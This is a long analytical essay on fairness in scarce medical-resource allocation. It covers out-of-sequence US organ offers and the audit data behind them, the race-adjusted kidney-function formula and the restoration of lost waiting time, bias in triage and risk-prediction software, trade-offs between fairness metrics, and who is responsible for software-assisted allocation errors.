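In an open offer, a coordinator picks a hospital and the hospital picks the patient. This is the usual way of skipping people. The official term for skipping people is allocation out of sequence, which OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines as offering, accepting or transplanting an organ in a way that deviates from the match run and is not consistent with policy. Policy allows some departures from the match run, and these don't count as out of sequence.

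*AOOS Workgroup Update*, by Wilkerson (2025), who chairs the network's working group on out-of-sequence allocation, puts the rate at about 1 percent in 2019 and 18 percent in 2024. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, by Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), reports a rise from 5 to 18 percent for livers alone. The estimates differ somewhat because they cover different organs and the network had no standard definition until 2025, but they all show a steep rise.

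Procurement organisations blame the pressure they are under. In 2020, with Congress criticising the organisations for wasted organs, regulators moved to grade each one and drop the worst performers from 2026. The grades depend partly on how many organs are transplanted. KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (2026) reports the organisations' complaint that they cannot control this number because surgeons make that decision. Hospitals have a reason to be choosy, because regulators and insurers look at how many of their patients survive the first year. So a coordinator may watch a kidney deteriorate while one team after another turns it down. If each refusal took half an hour, 40 refusals would take 20 hours, the average time a kidney spends outside the body before its transplant.

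Dorrie Dils, who heads the association of organ procurement organisations, concedes that patients and the public believe coordinators are following the list. She defends skipping patients as a desperate measure for lower-quality organs that hospitals have repeatedly refused.

Some cases fit that defence badly. According to the investigation in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 37 percent of the kidneys allocated out of order in 2024 were of above-average quality. Mid-America Transplant in St. Louis required open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, and later cut the limit to eight hours and then to six. Former employees in South Carolina described a spreadsheet of preferred doctors whom busy staff could phone to get rid of an organ quickly, though their chief executive said it was only for organs at risk of going to waste. In Ohio, an organisation that allocated more than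 a third of its organs out of order sent more of those to the Cleveland Clinic, where several of its leaders had worked, than to all other hospitals combined.

The organisation gets a fixed fee for each organ, so quick placement also saves it money on staff. This does not show that coordinators act in bad faith. In a heart case from Los Angeles, the motives seem mixed. The organisation had less than 12 hours to place the heart. After trying two patients, it offered the heart to a hospital that was already sending a surgeon for the same donor's lungs, which was convenient and perhaps also prudent. Damon Gault, who was eighth on the list, never got an offer and died six weeks later.

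### Did skipping save organs?

HRSA's *Staying Compliant* reports that the share of organs nobody used rose along with skipping, and that organisations that skip more patients also tend to leave more organs unused. HRSA concludes that the evidence does not support the coordinators' claim that skipping rescues organs.

That is fair, but the same figures do not show that skipping fails. An organisation that recovers more organs from old and sick donors will get more refusals, so it will probably skip more and waste more. Suppose 50 percent of difficult kidneys go unused if coordinators follow the list and 40 percent if they skip, while 5 percent of easy kidneys go unused either way. Organisation A never skips, and 10 percent of its kidneys are difficult. Organisation B always skips, and 50 percent of its kidneys are difficult.

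| | A: follows the list | B: skips |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult kidneys unused, per 100 recovered | 5 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
| Easy kidneys unused, per 100 recovered | 4.5 of 90 | 2.5 of 50 |
| Total unused | 9.5% | 22.5% |

B wastes more than twice as many kidneys even though skipping patients on the list helps. The national trend has the same weakness, because procurement organisations responded to the criticism in 2020 by recovering more organs from older and sicker donors.

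Henson and colleagues came closer to an answer for livers by using measures of organ use that adjust for some of these differences. Procurement organisations varied from 2 to 39 percent in how often they skipped patients, and those that skipped more did not get a better yield from their donors. Hospitals that took more livers out of sequence were also more willing to accept offers in general. This fits the coordinators' account of offering livers to hospitals they expect to accept, but it doesn't show that the livers would otherwise have gone to waste. Over the six years, coordinators also started skipping patients progressively earlier in the process, which is hard to reconcile with skipping being a last resort.

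The trend reversed in 2025, when skipping patients on the list became less common and the kidney discard rate fell by 7.2 percent, according to a press release from the Kidney Transplant Collaborative. If skipping had been saving large numbers of kidneys, discards should have risen. But there were also fewer deceased donors that year, so some of the kidneys that were hardest to place may never have entered the count.

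A better study would compare similar organs after the same number of hours, where coordinators switched to open offers for some and kept following the list for others. The changing time limits in St. Louis might allow a similar comparison, since a kidney at nine hours fell under the open-offer rule in one period but not in another. For now, the claim that skipping saves organs is unproven, and the available evidence leans against it.

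### Who lost

The investigation in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser counted more than 1,200 people in five years who died after coordinators skipped them when they were near the top of a transplant list. Being skipped did not necessarily cause these deaths, because the patients' doctors might have declined the organs anyway.

Departing from the list changed who received organs. About 80 percent of donated hearts in recent years went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but the share was below 40 percent when coordinators departed from the list. A hospital with an open offer can choose a healthier patient, who is more likely to survive the first year after the transplant, the period regulators measure. At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call. They gave reasonable explanations, such as that the patients lived nearby or had agreed to accept lower-quality organs.

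White patients made up 39 percent of the waiting list but already received 46 percent of transplants in the normal process. Their share rose to 50 percent when coordinators skipped people. Asian patients, men and college graduates also gained.

Even if skipping patients did save some organs, it would do harm that discard rates don't measure. Wilkerson argues that patients should need only to believe that organs are allocated in the order of the match run, with rare and justified exceptions, without having to understand how procurement works or what the bylaws require. Patients can't check this themselves, and the belief is false when nearly a fifth of transplants depart from that order.

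### What the bypass codes show

When coordinators pass over a candidate without making an offer, they enter a bypass code to record why. Analysts treat five of these codes as signs of allocation out of sequence:

| Code | Recorded reason |
|---|---|
| 861 | Operational, at the procurement organisation |
| 862 | Donor medical urgency |
| 863 | No offer because of an attempt at expedited placement |
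| 887 | Not offered, expedited placement |
| 799 | Other, with an explanation |

A query then searches the match runs for these codes, and the national rate is the share of allocations that contain one. The method is cheap, covers every organisation and doesn't need an expert panel to judge each case. But it relies on the people it monitors to report themselves.

Some organisations apparently don't report accurately when they skip patients on the list. Current or former employees at 14 organisations told the Times that their employers obscured open offers. Many phoned doctors directly, so the details never reached the central system. Others always gave "time constraints" as the reason, even when it was untrue. Several recorded an open offer only if it succeeded. This makes skipping patients look better at placing organs than it is, and makes the data unreliable for judging whether it works.

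Records can be incomplete even when staff fill them in honestly. At a meeting in September 2025, summarised by OPTN (2025), the network's data committee acknowledged that staff often enter the codes afterwards and that offers nobody accepts may be poorly documented. The flag is also based on the allocation rather than the operation. If a coordinator skips ten people to reach a patient who accepts, and the organ finally goes to somebody else, the record still describes the first allocation. The committee also discussed how to count one organ that appears on several match runs, or several organs that go to one patient. Each choice slightly changes the rate, even if coordinators did nothing differently.

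### When a "yes" becomes a "no"

A letter from HRSA (2025) to the network's president, dated 2 December, describes a more fundamental problem than a missing code. Mid-America Transplant had written to the network about open offers that begin with a proper offer. A hospital accepts an organ for one candidate, then decides to give it to another, a "backup". The procurement organisation typically responds by changing the first candidate's recorded "yes" to a "no".

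Suppose the fourth and fifth candidates on a match run are patients at the same hospital.

| | What happened | What the final record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth candidate | The hospital accepted the organ for her | The hospital declined it |
| Fifth candidate | Got the organ without an offer of his own | Got an offer and accepted it |
| The hospital's change of mind | Decided who got the organ | No trace |

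A record that shows a refusal followed by an acceptance for the next candidate appears fully compliant. It has no bypass code, so the national rate doesn't count the case. The switch may have been legitimate, because a hospital may give the organ to another suitable patient if the intended recipient cannot use it and it would otherwise be wasted. But with the original acceptance gone, an auditor cannot tell whether the switch was legitimate or favouritism, or even see that it happened. If the fourth candidate asked why she was still waiting, the record would show that her own doctors had refused the organ.

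Mid-America raised the matter itself, and HRSA does not accuse it of hiding anything. The letter describes the practice as a way to streamline transplants. But when HRSA staff looked at the raw data, they found other odd changes, including "yes" and "no" responses that later became bypasses and "no" responses that became "yes". The raw data evidently keep enough history to reveal these changes, whereas the final match run data contain only the latest response for each candidate. Auditors should therefore work from a record of every entry and the time it was made. Later corrections may be proper, but the original entries should be kept.

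### What the government did, and what changed

Before 2025, there was almost no enforcement. The network's oversight committee closed more than 99.5 percent of the cases it reviewed without action, usually because it concluded that the organ had been at risk. In five years it took no action stronger than a notice of noncompliance, its mildest measure. Its members were mostly transplant doctors and procurement officials.

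In February 2025, HRSA (2025) told the network that its data showed potentially widespread non-compliance and gave it until 31 March to produce a plan. In the same directive, HRSA rejected the coordinators' main legal argument, which relied on an exception in federal rules for organs that would otherwise go to waste. HRSA holds that only the hospital that has received the organ may use the exception, that it covers only that organ, and that it gives procurement organisations no authority to skip anyone. HRSA also holds that offers must go to individual patients and never to hospitals, which rules out any open offer.

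In the same directive, HRSA noted that network policy did not define "offer", so coordinators could make one by phone or text message, where nobody could audit it. HRSA asked for a definition, better codes for refusals, an audit of the "other" code, and a tool to show the public how often patients lose their turn.

The public dashboard followed in August 2025. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* presents it as a way for patients, clinicians and researchers to help spot patterns. HRSA also began compiling monthly compliance reports on all 55 organisations, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026). HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* uses an invented organisation to show what these reports check. They compare the organisation's rate of skipping patients with the national rate, and list how far down the match run the skipping began,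 how good the kidneys were and which hospitals received them. A hospital that gets 3 percent of an organisation's organs but 40 percent of those allocated out of order would stand out, so this is a reasonable test for favouritism.

Skipping patients on the list has become less common. The sample report gives a median rate of 15.5 percent across all organisations for the year to November 2025, with kidneys at 18.5 percent and hearts at 4.9 percent, though some of its figures are only illustrative. *Good news for the weekend*, a blog post by aritang, quotes a January 2026 New York Times article that put the rate at about 9 percent of transplants in recent months, down from nearly 20 percent in 2024. OPTN's April board minutes (2026) also noted a reduction since 2025, without giving a figure, and suggested that closer oversight had already changed behaviour.

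That seems likely, because the rate fell before any tougher rule took effect. But the rate depends on the bypass codes, so staff could lower it by recording a skipped patient as a refusal. HRSA's letter doesn't include a count of changed responses. Most of the fall is probably real, because halving the national rate would take a great deal of relabelling and the agency is now reading the raw data, but the exact share is uncertain.

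The formal rules are moving slowly. The working group's draft would require offers to go through the network's electronic system with a time stamp. In August 2026, the board was still preparing for a September vote on whether to send the policy out for public comment, according to the OPTN (2026) agenda. In July, HRSA (2026) announced that it was pursuing a regulation that would, for the first time, let the health secretary directly enforce specific critical transplant policies. The government has also moved to remove the organisation that serves Kentucky, but HRSA (2026) attributes that to patient safety failures and does not mention skipping.

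Outsiders can now see less of the enforcement in one respect. The oversight committee has met only in closed session since November 2025, and HRSA (2026) confirms that the public gets no summaries. Some cases involve identifiable patients, which is a good reason to close part of a meeting, but it is less clear why the public should not learn how many cases the committee upheld.

Organ procurement organisations also remain under pressure to place organs. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026) reports that the final rule of 3 November keeps the performance grades and is expected to open 35 service areas to competition. An organisation can therefore lose its territory for placing too few organs, while its coordinators must keep making offers they expect hospitals to refuse.

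Frequent breaches may also be a sign that the ranking itself works badly. According to HRSA (2026), lung patients were skipped more often after the network introduced a new way of ranking them in 2023, and the network responded by proposing changes to the ranking as well as stricter compliance. The board has already put some changes to the lung score into effect through emergency action (HRSA, 2026).

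### Could a forecast of refusal justify skipping a patient?

A coordinator who skips 50 people to save a kidney is predicting that their surgeons would all refuse it. A machine learning model trained on past offers could improve on her guess by estimating the chance that each candidate's team would accept, based on the donor's age, the organ's condition, the hours since its recovery and each hospital's habits. HRSA's compliance reports already include a simpler measure of those habits, the offer acceptance ratio, which compares the number of offers a hospital accepts with the number it would be expected to accept. Among the kidney programmes in the sample report, the ratio ranges from 0.24 to 2.15.

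Under the present rules, coordinators may not depart from the match run to prevent waste, however accurate the forecast they rely on. They would need an approved exception to the policy. A recommendation described by OPTN (2025) would continue to allow such exceptions until the end of 2026, provided that the board approved each protocol, limited its duration and published it. According to HRSA's guidance for coordinators, no exceptions for expedited placement are currently approved.

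Whether the rules should change is a harder question, because skipping affects a whole group of patients, and a forecast that is nearly certain about each patient can be quite unreliable about the group. Suppose the model gives each of the first 50 candidates a 98 percent chance of refusal, and is right. If the refusals are independent, the chance that all 50 would refuse is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. In the other 64 percent of cases, skipping them takes the kidney from somebody who would have received it. The true figure would be lower than 64 percent, because refusals are not really independent: a bad kidney puts off every surgeon.

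Forecasts would also tend to work poorly for the patients who are hardest to match. Marcus's doctors had declined other kidneys because his antibodies would have attacked them. A model that relied on that history would have predicted another refusal, even though his surgeon was offering to collect this kidney in person. A better model would include the antibody tests, but no model has every fact that might change a surgeon's mind.

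If the final record lists acceptances as refusals, a model trained on it will wrongly predict that some hospitals would refuse organs they want. The model's mistakes could also go uncorrected, because when coordinators skip a patient based on a predicted refusal, nobody finds out whether the surgeon would have accepted, and the error never appears in the data for the next version. To prevent this, coordinators would have to keep making some offers that the model predicts will be refused.

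A forecast seems much easier to defend if it speeds up offers without changing the order of patients. The January board minutes (OPTN, 2026) describe a proposed fast track for kidneys that are hard to place. In one version, several hospitals would evaluate the same kidney at once, and it would go to the highest-ranked candidate whose team accepted. A model could help decide which kidneys enter the fast track. If it wrongly predicted that Marcus's surgeon would refuse, the surgeon could still accept, and Marcus would keep his place. Hospitals could also say in advance which organs they would never take for a given patient. That would save as much time as a forecast, and the refusal would come from the doctors responsible for the patient.

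Patients could use the forecasts too. Katherine Screws of Phoenix expected to wait about six months for an intestine. Long after that, still waiting, she arranged a meeting with a procurement organisation and learned from its data how much hospitals differ in the organs they accept. She joined the list at a hospital across the country and had her transplant within weeks, KSAT reports.

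## Can an operator follow the rules and still allocate unfairly?

An operator can follow every rule and still treat patients unfairly if a rule depends on a faulty number. A transplant coordinator who offers a kidney to candidates strictly in the order of the match run is following the rules. But that order depends heavily on waiting time, and for more than 20 years a common method of estimating kidney function made many Black patients start their wait later than white patients with the same blood results.

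### The kidney formula

Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. The estimate is normally above 90 in adults under 60. Adults on the American kidney transplant list start to gain waiting time when their estimate falls to 20 or they start dialysis (Poff, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, 2022).

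In 1999, researchers published a formula for estimating kidney function that raised the score of every Black patient. Black participants in their study had higher creatinine than white participants with the same measured kidney function, which the researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. Only 12 percent of the participants were Black. A 2009 formula, which became one of the most widely used, raised Black patients' scores by 16 percent, according to Poff (2021) in *Reassess Inclusion of Race in Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculation*.

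Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each had a score of 18 before this adjustment. The white patient began gaining waiting time that day. For the Black patient, the laboratory multiplied 18 by 1.16 and reported 20.9, so waiting time did not start. The same happened to Black patients with any score between about 17.2 and 20. A Black patient who lost two points of kidney function a year took nearly a year and a half to drop from 20 to 17.2, and kept that disadvantage for the rest of the wait.

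Until July 2022, the transplant network allowed kidney-function formulas with or without the race adjustment, so the same patient could gain waiting time at one hospital but not at another, even though both followed the rules. Some hospitals dropped the adjustment before then. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago did so in November 2021, as Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues report in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026). A coordinator reading the match run could hardly have noticed the difference, because a start date does not show which formula produced it.

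*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* makes a serious case for the race adjustment, arguing that patients should qualify for the same treatment when they have the same expected kidney function, rather than the same creatinine level. If Black patients do have higher creatinine at the same level of function, ignoring race makes their kidneys look worse than they are.

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2009 formula's estimates with direct measurements in Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The table shows how far the average estimate was from the measurement.

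| Measured kidney function | Error with the adjustment | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| 30 to 35 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 40 to 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

The adjustment worked well at 40 to 45, where it doesn't affect waiting time, and badly near the cut-off. Any imprecise formula would produce part of this pattern, because it tends to overestimate for people with unusually low measurements and underestimate for people with high ones. But across the whole range from 15 to 45, the adjusted estimates were still further off on average, at 3.1 points too high, compared with 1.7 too low for the unadjusted ones. Zelnick and colleagues estimated that the adjustment delayed the median patient's eligibility by 1.9 years.

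Leaving race out has not made the estimates equally accurate for everyone. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled 12 studies and found that formulas with race often overestimated Black patients' kidney function, while removing the race multiplier could lead to underestimates. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found the newer race-free creatinine formula less accurate in Black than in white patients. An underestimate lets a transplant candidate start accruing waiting time early, but it could also rule out a healthy relative who wants to donate. Formulas based on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, showed little bias in either group in Yan's pooled results, although they overestimated function in Zelnick's patients.

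### Giving the time back

In January 2023, the network required every kidney programme to look for Black candidates whom the adjustment had delayed and to apply to restore their lost waiting time. The committees behind the policy had proposed making this voluntary because they expected hospitals to object to the work, but most public comments were in favour of a requirement.

A candidate qualifies with an old laboratory report showing a score that was above 20 with the adjustment and at or below 20 without it. In Poff's examples, a score that falls from 22 to 19 when the adjustment is removed counts, but one that falls from 14 to 11 does not, because that patient was below the cut-off either way. The second patient may well have lost time in an earlier year, but needs a report from that year to prove it.

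Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in March 2026, using data on 181,314 candidates, of whom 31 percent were Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time each, HealthDay (2026) reports. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 a month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund says the rate levelled off because the policy has finished repaying a historical debt. That may be part of the reason, but the rate among all other candidates declined equally fast, so something unrelated to the policy probably contributed too.

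Other candidates do not seem to have lost anything. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have cut the others' rate by about 2.4 per 1,000. Their rate instead rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that transplants increased overall during the study, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) notes. Even if the others had lost 2.4 per 1,000, they would have given up places they held only because of the formula.

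The correction is also flawed because it depends on old records. Of 274 candidates whom Northwestern reviewed, 109 got waiting time back, and for another 104 the hospital could not find a report that qualified. Nationally, 32 percent of Black candidates' listings gained time in the first year, and the share varied between hospitals. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that Jesse Schold, who led the national research, suspects that patients with better access to care also had more old test results. If so, the correction gives less help to patients who had worse access to care.

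A hospital could also comply with little effort. The committees considered making each programme submit a full list of which Black candidates were eligible and which were not, but collecting the lists would have required another public consultation and delayed the policy. They settled for a signed statement that the review was complete. A hospital that searched only its own computer could sign the same statement as one that phoned every clinic a patient had used. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposed that programmes write down which sources they will search and record what they found for each new candidate. According to OPTN, that became policy in September 2025. An auditor can now see whether a hospital followed its own plan, but each hospital still chooses how thorough the plan is.

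### Predicting the wrong thing

Software can also accurately estimate the wrong thing, unlike the kidney formula, which estimated the right thing inaccurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The programme was for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost.

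Sick people need more treatment, so cost partly reflects medical need, but it understated the needs of Black patients. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The software learned this pattern from the records and gave Black patients lower scores. Among patients who scored just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients from both groups, the share of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 18 to 47 percent.

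Staff who enrolled patients in order of score followed the programme's rules. An ordinary accuracy check would not have exposed the problem, because the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Doctors could also consider patients with lower scores, but Obermeyer's team found that the doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias. The team then contacted the developer, and together they worked on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. That autumn, New York's regulators wrote to the developer's parent company, asking it to stop using the software unless it could show that the software was not discriminatory.

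Few developers seem to look closely at the goal they set for their software. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers on software that allocates scarce resources, most of them in health care. Only about a third of the papers gave any ethical reason for the software's goal, and very few looked for bias.

The choice of allocation policy matters even when nobody makes a statistical mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) simulated 500 patients who needed 50 scanning slots and 30 monitored beds. One policy served patients whose predicted risk was above a threshold, and another served those who stood to gain most. Both used equally accurate predictions, but the second produced 18 to 25 percent more total benefit. This doesn't prove that the second policy is better, since it was designed to maximise that measure,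 but it does show that a hospital could buy a highly accurate model and still not know which patients would get the beds.

### Severity scores and ventilators

Under many American crisis guidelines, patients with low scores on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) got ventilators first. SOFA assigns up to four points for failure in each of six organ systems, and a higher total means a lower expected chance of survival.

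*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) tested the score on 113,158 Black and white patients from 27 hospitals. The score overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation based on who actually died, a common guideline would have wrongly denied top priority to 9.4 percent of all Black patients. A triage team could add up every point correctly and still rank a patient below someone less likely to survive.

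Creatinine, which SOFA uses to assess kidney function, was again part of the cause, and leaving it out reduced the bias. A patient with chronic kidney disease may have had high creatinine for years without being at imminent risk of dying from the disease. Black patients would lose priority for ventilators because SOFA makes them look sicker than they are, whereas they lost priority for kidneys because a formula made them look healthier.

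A hospital could fix this fault without choosing between fairness and saving lives. The guidelines that used SOFA were meant to save as many patients as possible, and a score that is inaccurate for a quarter of the patients in the study works against that goal.

### Three measures of fairness that can conflict

Researchers have several statistical tests for whether software treats groups fairly. Three are especially common:

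- Equal selection rates mean that the same share of each group gets the resource.
- Equal error rates mean that, among patients who would survive with a bed, the software turns away the same share of each group. It also gives beds to the same share of those who would die even with one.
- Calibration means that a score has the same meaning in every group. Of the patients with a predicted 80 percent chance of survival, about 80 percent survive, whichever group they belong to.

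A hospital often cannot meet all three at once, even though each sounds reasonable. Suppose two groups, each of 100 patients, need intensive care, and there are 100 beds. The software estimates every patient's chance of surviving with a bed at either 80 or 20 percent, and these estimates are accurate in both groups. The hospital gives the beds to everyone with an 80 percent chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
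|---|---|---|
| Patients with an 80% chance | 75 | 25 |
| Patients with a 20% chance | 25 | 75 |
| Patients who get a bed | 75 | 25 |
| Would survive with a bed | 65 | 35 |
| Would survive, but turned away | 5 of 65 (8%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Would die anyway, but get a bed | 15 of 35 (43%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

The software is perfectly calibrated, and 80 of the patients who get beds survive. But group A gets three times as many beds as group B, and a patient in group B who could have survived is more than five times as likely to be turned away as one in group A.

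To make both error rates roughly equal, at about 32 percent, the hospital would have to move 20 beds from patients in group A with an 80 percent chance to patients in group B with a 20 percent chance. Twelve fewer people would survive. To give each group 50 beds, it would have to move 25, and 15 fewer people would survive. In either case, some patients in group B would get beds while patients in group A with the same chance would not.

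Better software would reduce this conflict but could remove it only by predicting perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If two groups have different survival rates and prediction is imperfect, the average calibrated score cannot be equal across the groups both among survivors and among those who die.

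Each measure suits a different allocation principle. A guideline that aims to maximise benefit needs calibration, because ranking patients by their predicted chances saves the most lives only if the same prediction corresponds to the same actual chance in every group. Equal selection rates come closest to equal treatment, and a lottery among all 200 patients would produce them on average. Equal error rates fit a narrower kind of equal treatment, in which patients who could benefit should have the same chance of a bed whatever their group.

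None of these measures suits a guideline that favours the worst off. The Dutch rule that puts younger generations first will select fewer people from an older population, as its drafters intended. The measures also fail to explain the kidney correction, which gave specific people back the time they had lost without aiming for a set share of transplants. Its reasoning is closer to that of the Dutch priority for care workers, which is based on what society owes them for past exposure.

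A hospital that wants "fair" software from a developer therefore has to work out which measure of fairness its guideline supports, and check the software's score against the criterion in that guideline. The software in Obermeyer's study was well calibrated for cost and badly calibrated for health. Defenders of the old kidney adjustment also relied on calibration, and the weak point in their argument was whether the estimates were accurate near a score of 20.

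### What should the operator do?

An operator who suspects that a computer-supplied number is wrong should first try to correct it, which often breaks no rule. Under the kidney policy, doctors have long been able to use a direct measurement instead of an estimate. A doctor who doubted a Black patient's score of 20.9 could have ordered one, and a result of 18 would have let the patient start accruing waiting time under the existing rules. But direct measurement is complicated and expensive, so few patients get it.

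Knowing what to do is harder if the facts are right but the rule itself seems unjust. The operator can apply the rule, openly depart from it, or report it to whoever can change it, and can combine reporting with either of the other two.

The best reason to apply the rule is that breaking it harms another patient. When a doctor refuses on grounds of conscience to perform an operation, the patient can usually find another doctor. But a doctor who ignores the age rule and gives the last bed to the 61-year-old takes it from the 59-year-old, who had a claim to it under a published rule and may die without it. If she cannot bring herself to apply the rule, she can hand the decision to a colleague who will, which respects her conscience without changing either patient's chances.

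Operators also see too few patients to judge whether a rule is unfair to a group, and their own corrections may be worse. When transplant coordinators departed from the match run, for example, white patients' share of the organs rose. Or suppose that in 2015 a kidney specialist had secretly backdated her Black patients' waiting time. They would have moved ahead of Black patients elsewhere whom the same kidney-function formula had held back, and nobody would have learned that the formula was at fault.

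One argument for discretion is that rules change slowly. The race adjustment lasted from 1999 until 2022. Even during Northwestern's one-year review, nine candidates died and 26 left the list before the hospital could consider them. Following the same procedure for everyone does little for such patients. The people who write rules also cannot foresee every case, and a doctor at the bedside may know that following a rule would defeat its purpose.

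Consistency seems to take priority when the disagreement is about values and a legitimate authority has already settled it. Dutch doctors, ethicists and members of parliament argued about the age rule in public. A doctor on the losing side has good reason to keep arguing, but not to apply her own rule to the patients who arrive during her shift.

Openly departing from a rule is easier to defend when the rule works against its own stated aim and the patient cannot wait for a revision. For example, a guideline might give the last ventilator to the patient with the better chance of survival, as measured by SOFA. One patient scores three points worse only because of her creatinine, and her file shows that it has been at that level for ten years. Her doctor could ask the triage team to compare both patients without the kidney points, record why, and tell the hospital the same day. The doctor would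 be breaking the scoring instruction to serve the guideline's stated aim. The same reason would apply to a white patient with the same history, so the doctor would not have to take race into account, which the Dutch protocol, for one, forbids.

Adding a bonus for every Black patient because SOFA is biased on average would be much harder to justify. It would help some patients whose scores were accurate, and one doctor would be setting policy for a whole group. If a group needs a correction, the authority that wrote the guideline should make it, so that it applies at every hospital.

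Openness is essential because others can't tell a hidden departure from the rules from favouritism. A compliance score should still count the ventilator decision as a breach, but an assessor could list it separately with the doctor's reasons. A committee could then decide whether to correct the doctor or the rule. If several teams independently record the same objection, that is useful evidence that the rule needs revising.

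Hospitals also have to look for faults that no individual operator could report. They can compare scores with outcomes for each group, or rerun past allocations without a suspect factor and see which patients' places change. These checks matter most under supervised autonomy, where doctors might never open the file that looks wrong.

Reports need to reach someone with the power to act. In the kidney case, a congressional committee asked medical organisations about race in clinical formulas in 2020, and the transplant network set up a working group in March 2021. Hospitals that had already dropped the race adjustment supported the change, including Northwell Health in New York, whose comment appears in OPTN's *Reassess Inclusion of Race in Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Equation*. The ban on the adjustment took effect 16 months after the working group began, and hospitals started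 restoring patients' waiting time less than six months later. The dispute continues in court for some patients, including a Black veteran whom a federal judge allowed in February 2026 to proceed with a suit over his delayed transplant (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*).

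## Who answers for a breach, and what does the law require of the operator?

When an allocation breaks the guideline, the operator is the easiest person to blame, because her name is beside the decision in the log. But the European and American rules for this kind of software put nearly all their duties on the developer and the hospital. The operator's own duties come mainly from the general law on medical negligence and professional conduct, which developed around doctors who made their own decisions. How that law applies to decisions shared with software is unsettled. Bignami, Berdini and Bellini (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, report that when automated triage contributes to an error, current regulations do not make clear whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is responsible.

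### Why a human has to answer

One reason to hold a human responsible is that software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, fine it or take away its licence, and it cannot owe a patient's family an explanation. Another is that somebody has to interpret the guidelines, deciding what "very unlikely to survive" means for a particular patient and what to do when two rules conflict.

Both reasons are sound, but neither shows that the operator in particular is responsible. The first excludes only the machine, which leaves everyone who wrote the guideline or built, bought or used the software. The second makes whoever interpreted the guideline responsible, and much of that interpretation happens months before the patient arrives, when a programmer turns a phrase in the guideline into a number. The better argument for holding the operator responsible is that she has the last chance to prevent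 the error and may know something about the patient that nobody else does, though this argument works only if she can act on what she knows.

A doctor often can't oversee an AI ranking effectively, but she can still be blamed when it fails. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drones and other technology for disaster response, uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for failures that a whole organisation produced. The report also takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to change the result, access to the relevant information, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. A rushed doctor who isn't allowed to override the ranking fails the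 first two, however conscientious she is.

Excusing the operator can leave nobody to blame. Designers can say they built only an early version, managers can say they followed expert advice, and the operator can say the system acted by itself. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Longo, following Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, describes four kinds. There may be nobody it is fair to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the people it affected, no public body that explains it to citizens, or nobody with enough awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. The last gap matters most to future patients, and blaming someone afterwards does not close it.

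### One wrong allocation

Suppose a Dutch hospital in code black has one free bed and two patients with the same chance of survival and expected length of stay. One is a 45-year-old nurse who caught COVID-19 through repeated risky contact with patients while protective equipment was short, so the national protocol gives her priority. The other is a 38-year-old teacher. The nurse's admission note gives her profession but not how she was exposed. The software treats the missing fact as a "no", applies the age rule and recommends the teacher. The doctor leading the triage team accepts the recommendation, and the nurse dies.

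The protocol made her priority depend on a fact that an ordinary admission note may leave out. It could have included a standard question for hospitals to ask, or instructions for teams when the answer is unknown.

The developer could have made the program distinguish "no" from "unknown" and return the unknown cases to the doctor. This small change would have prevented the error in every hospital that used the program.

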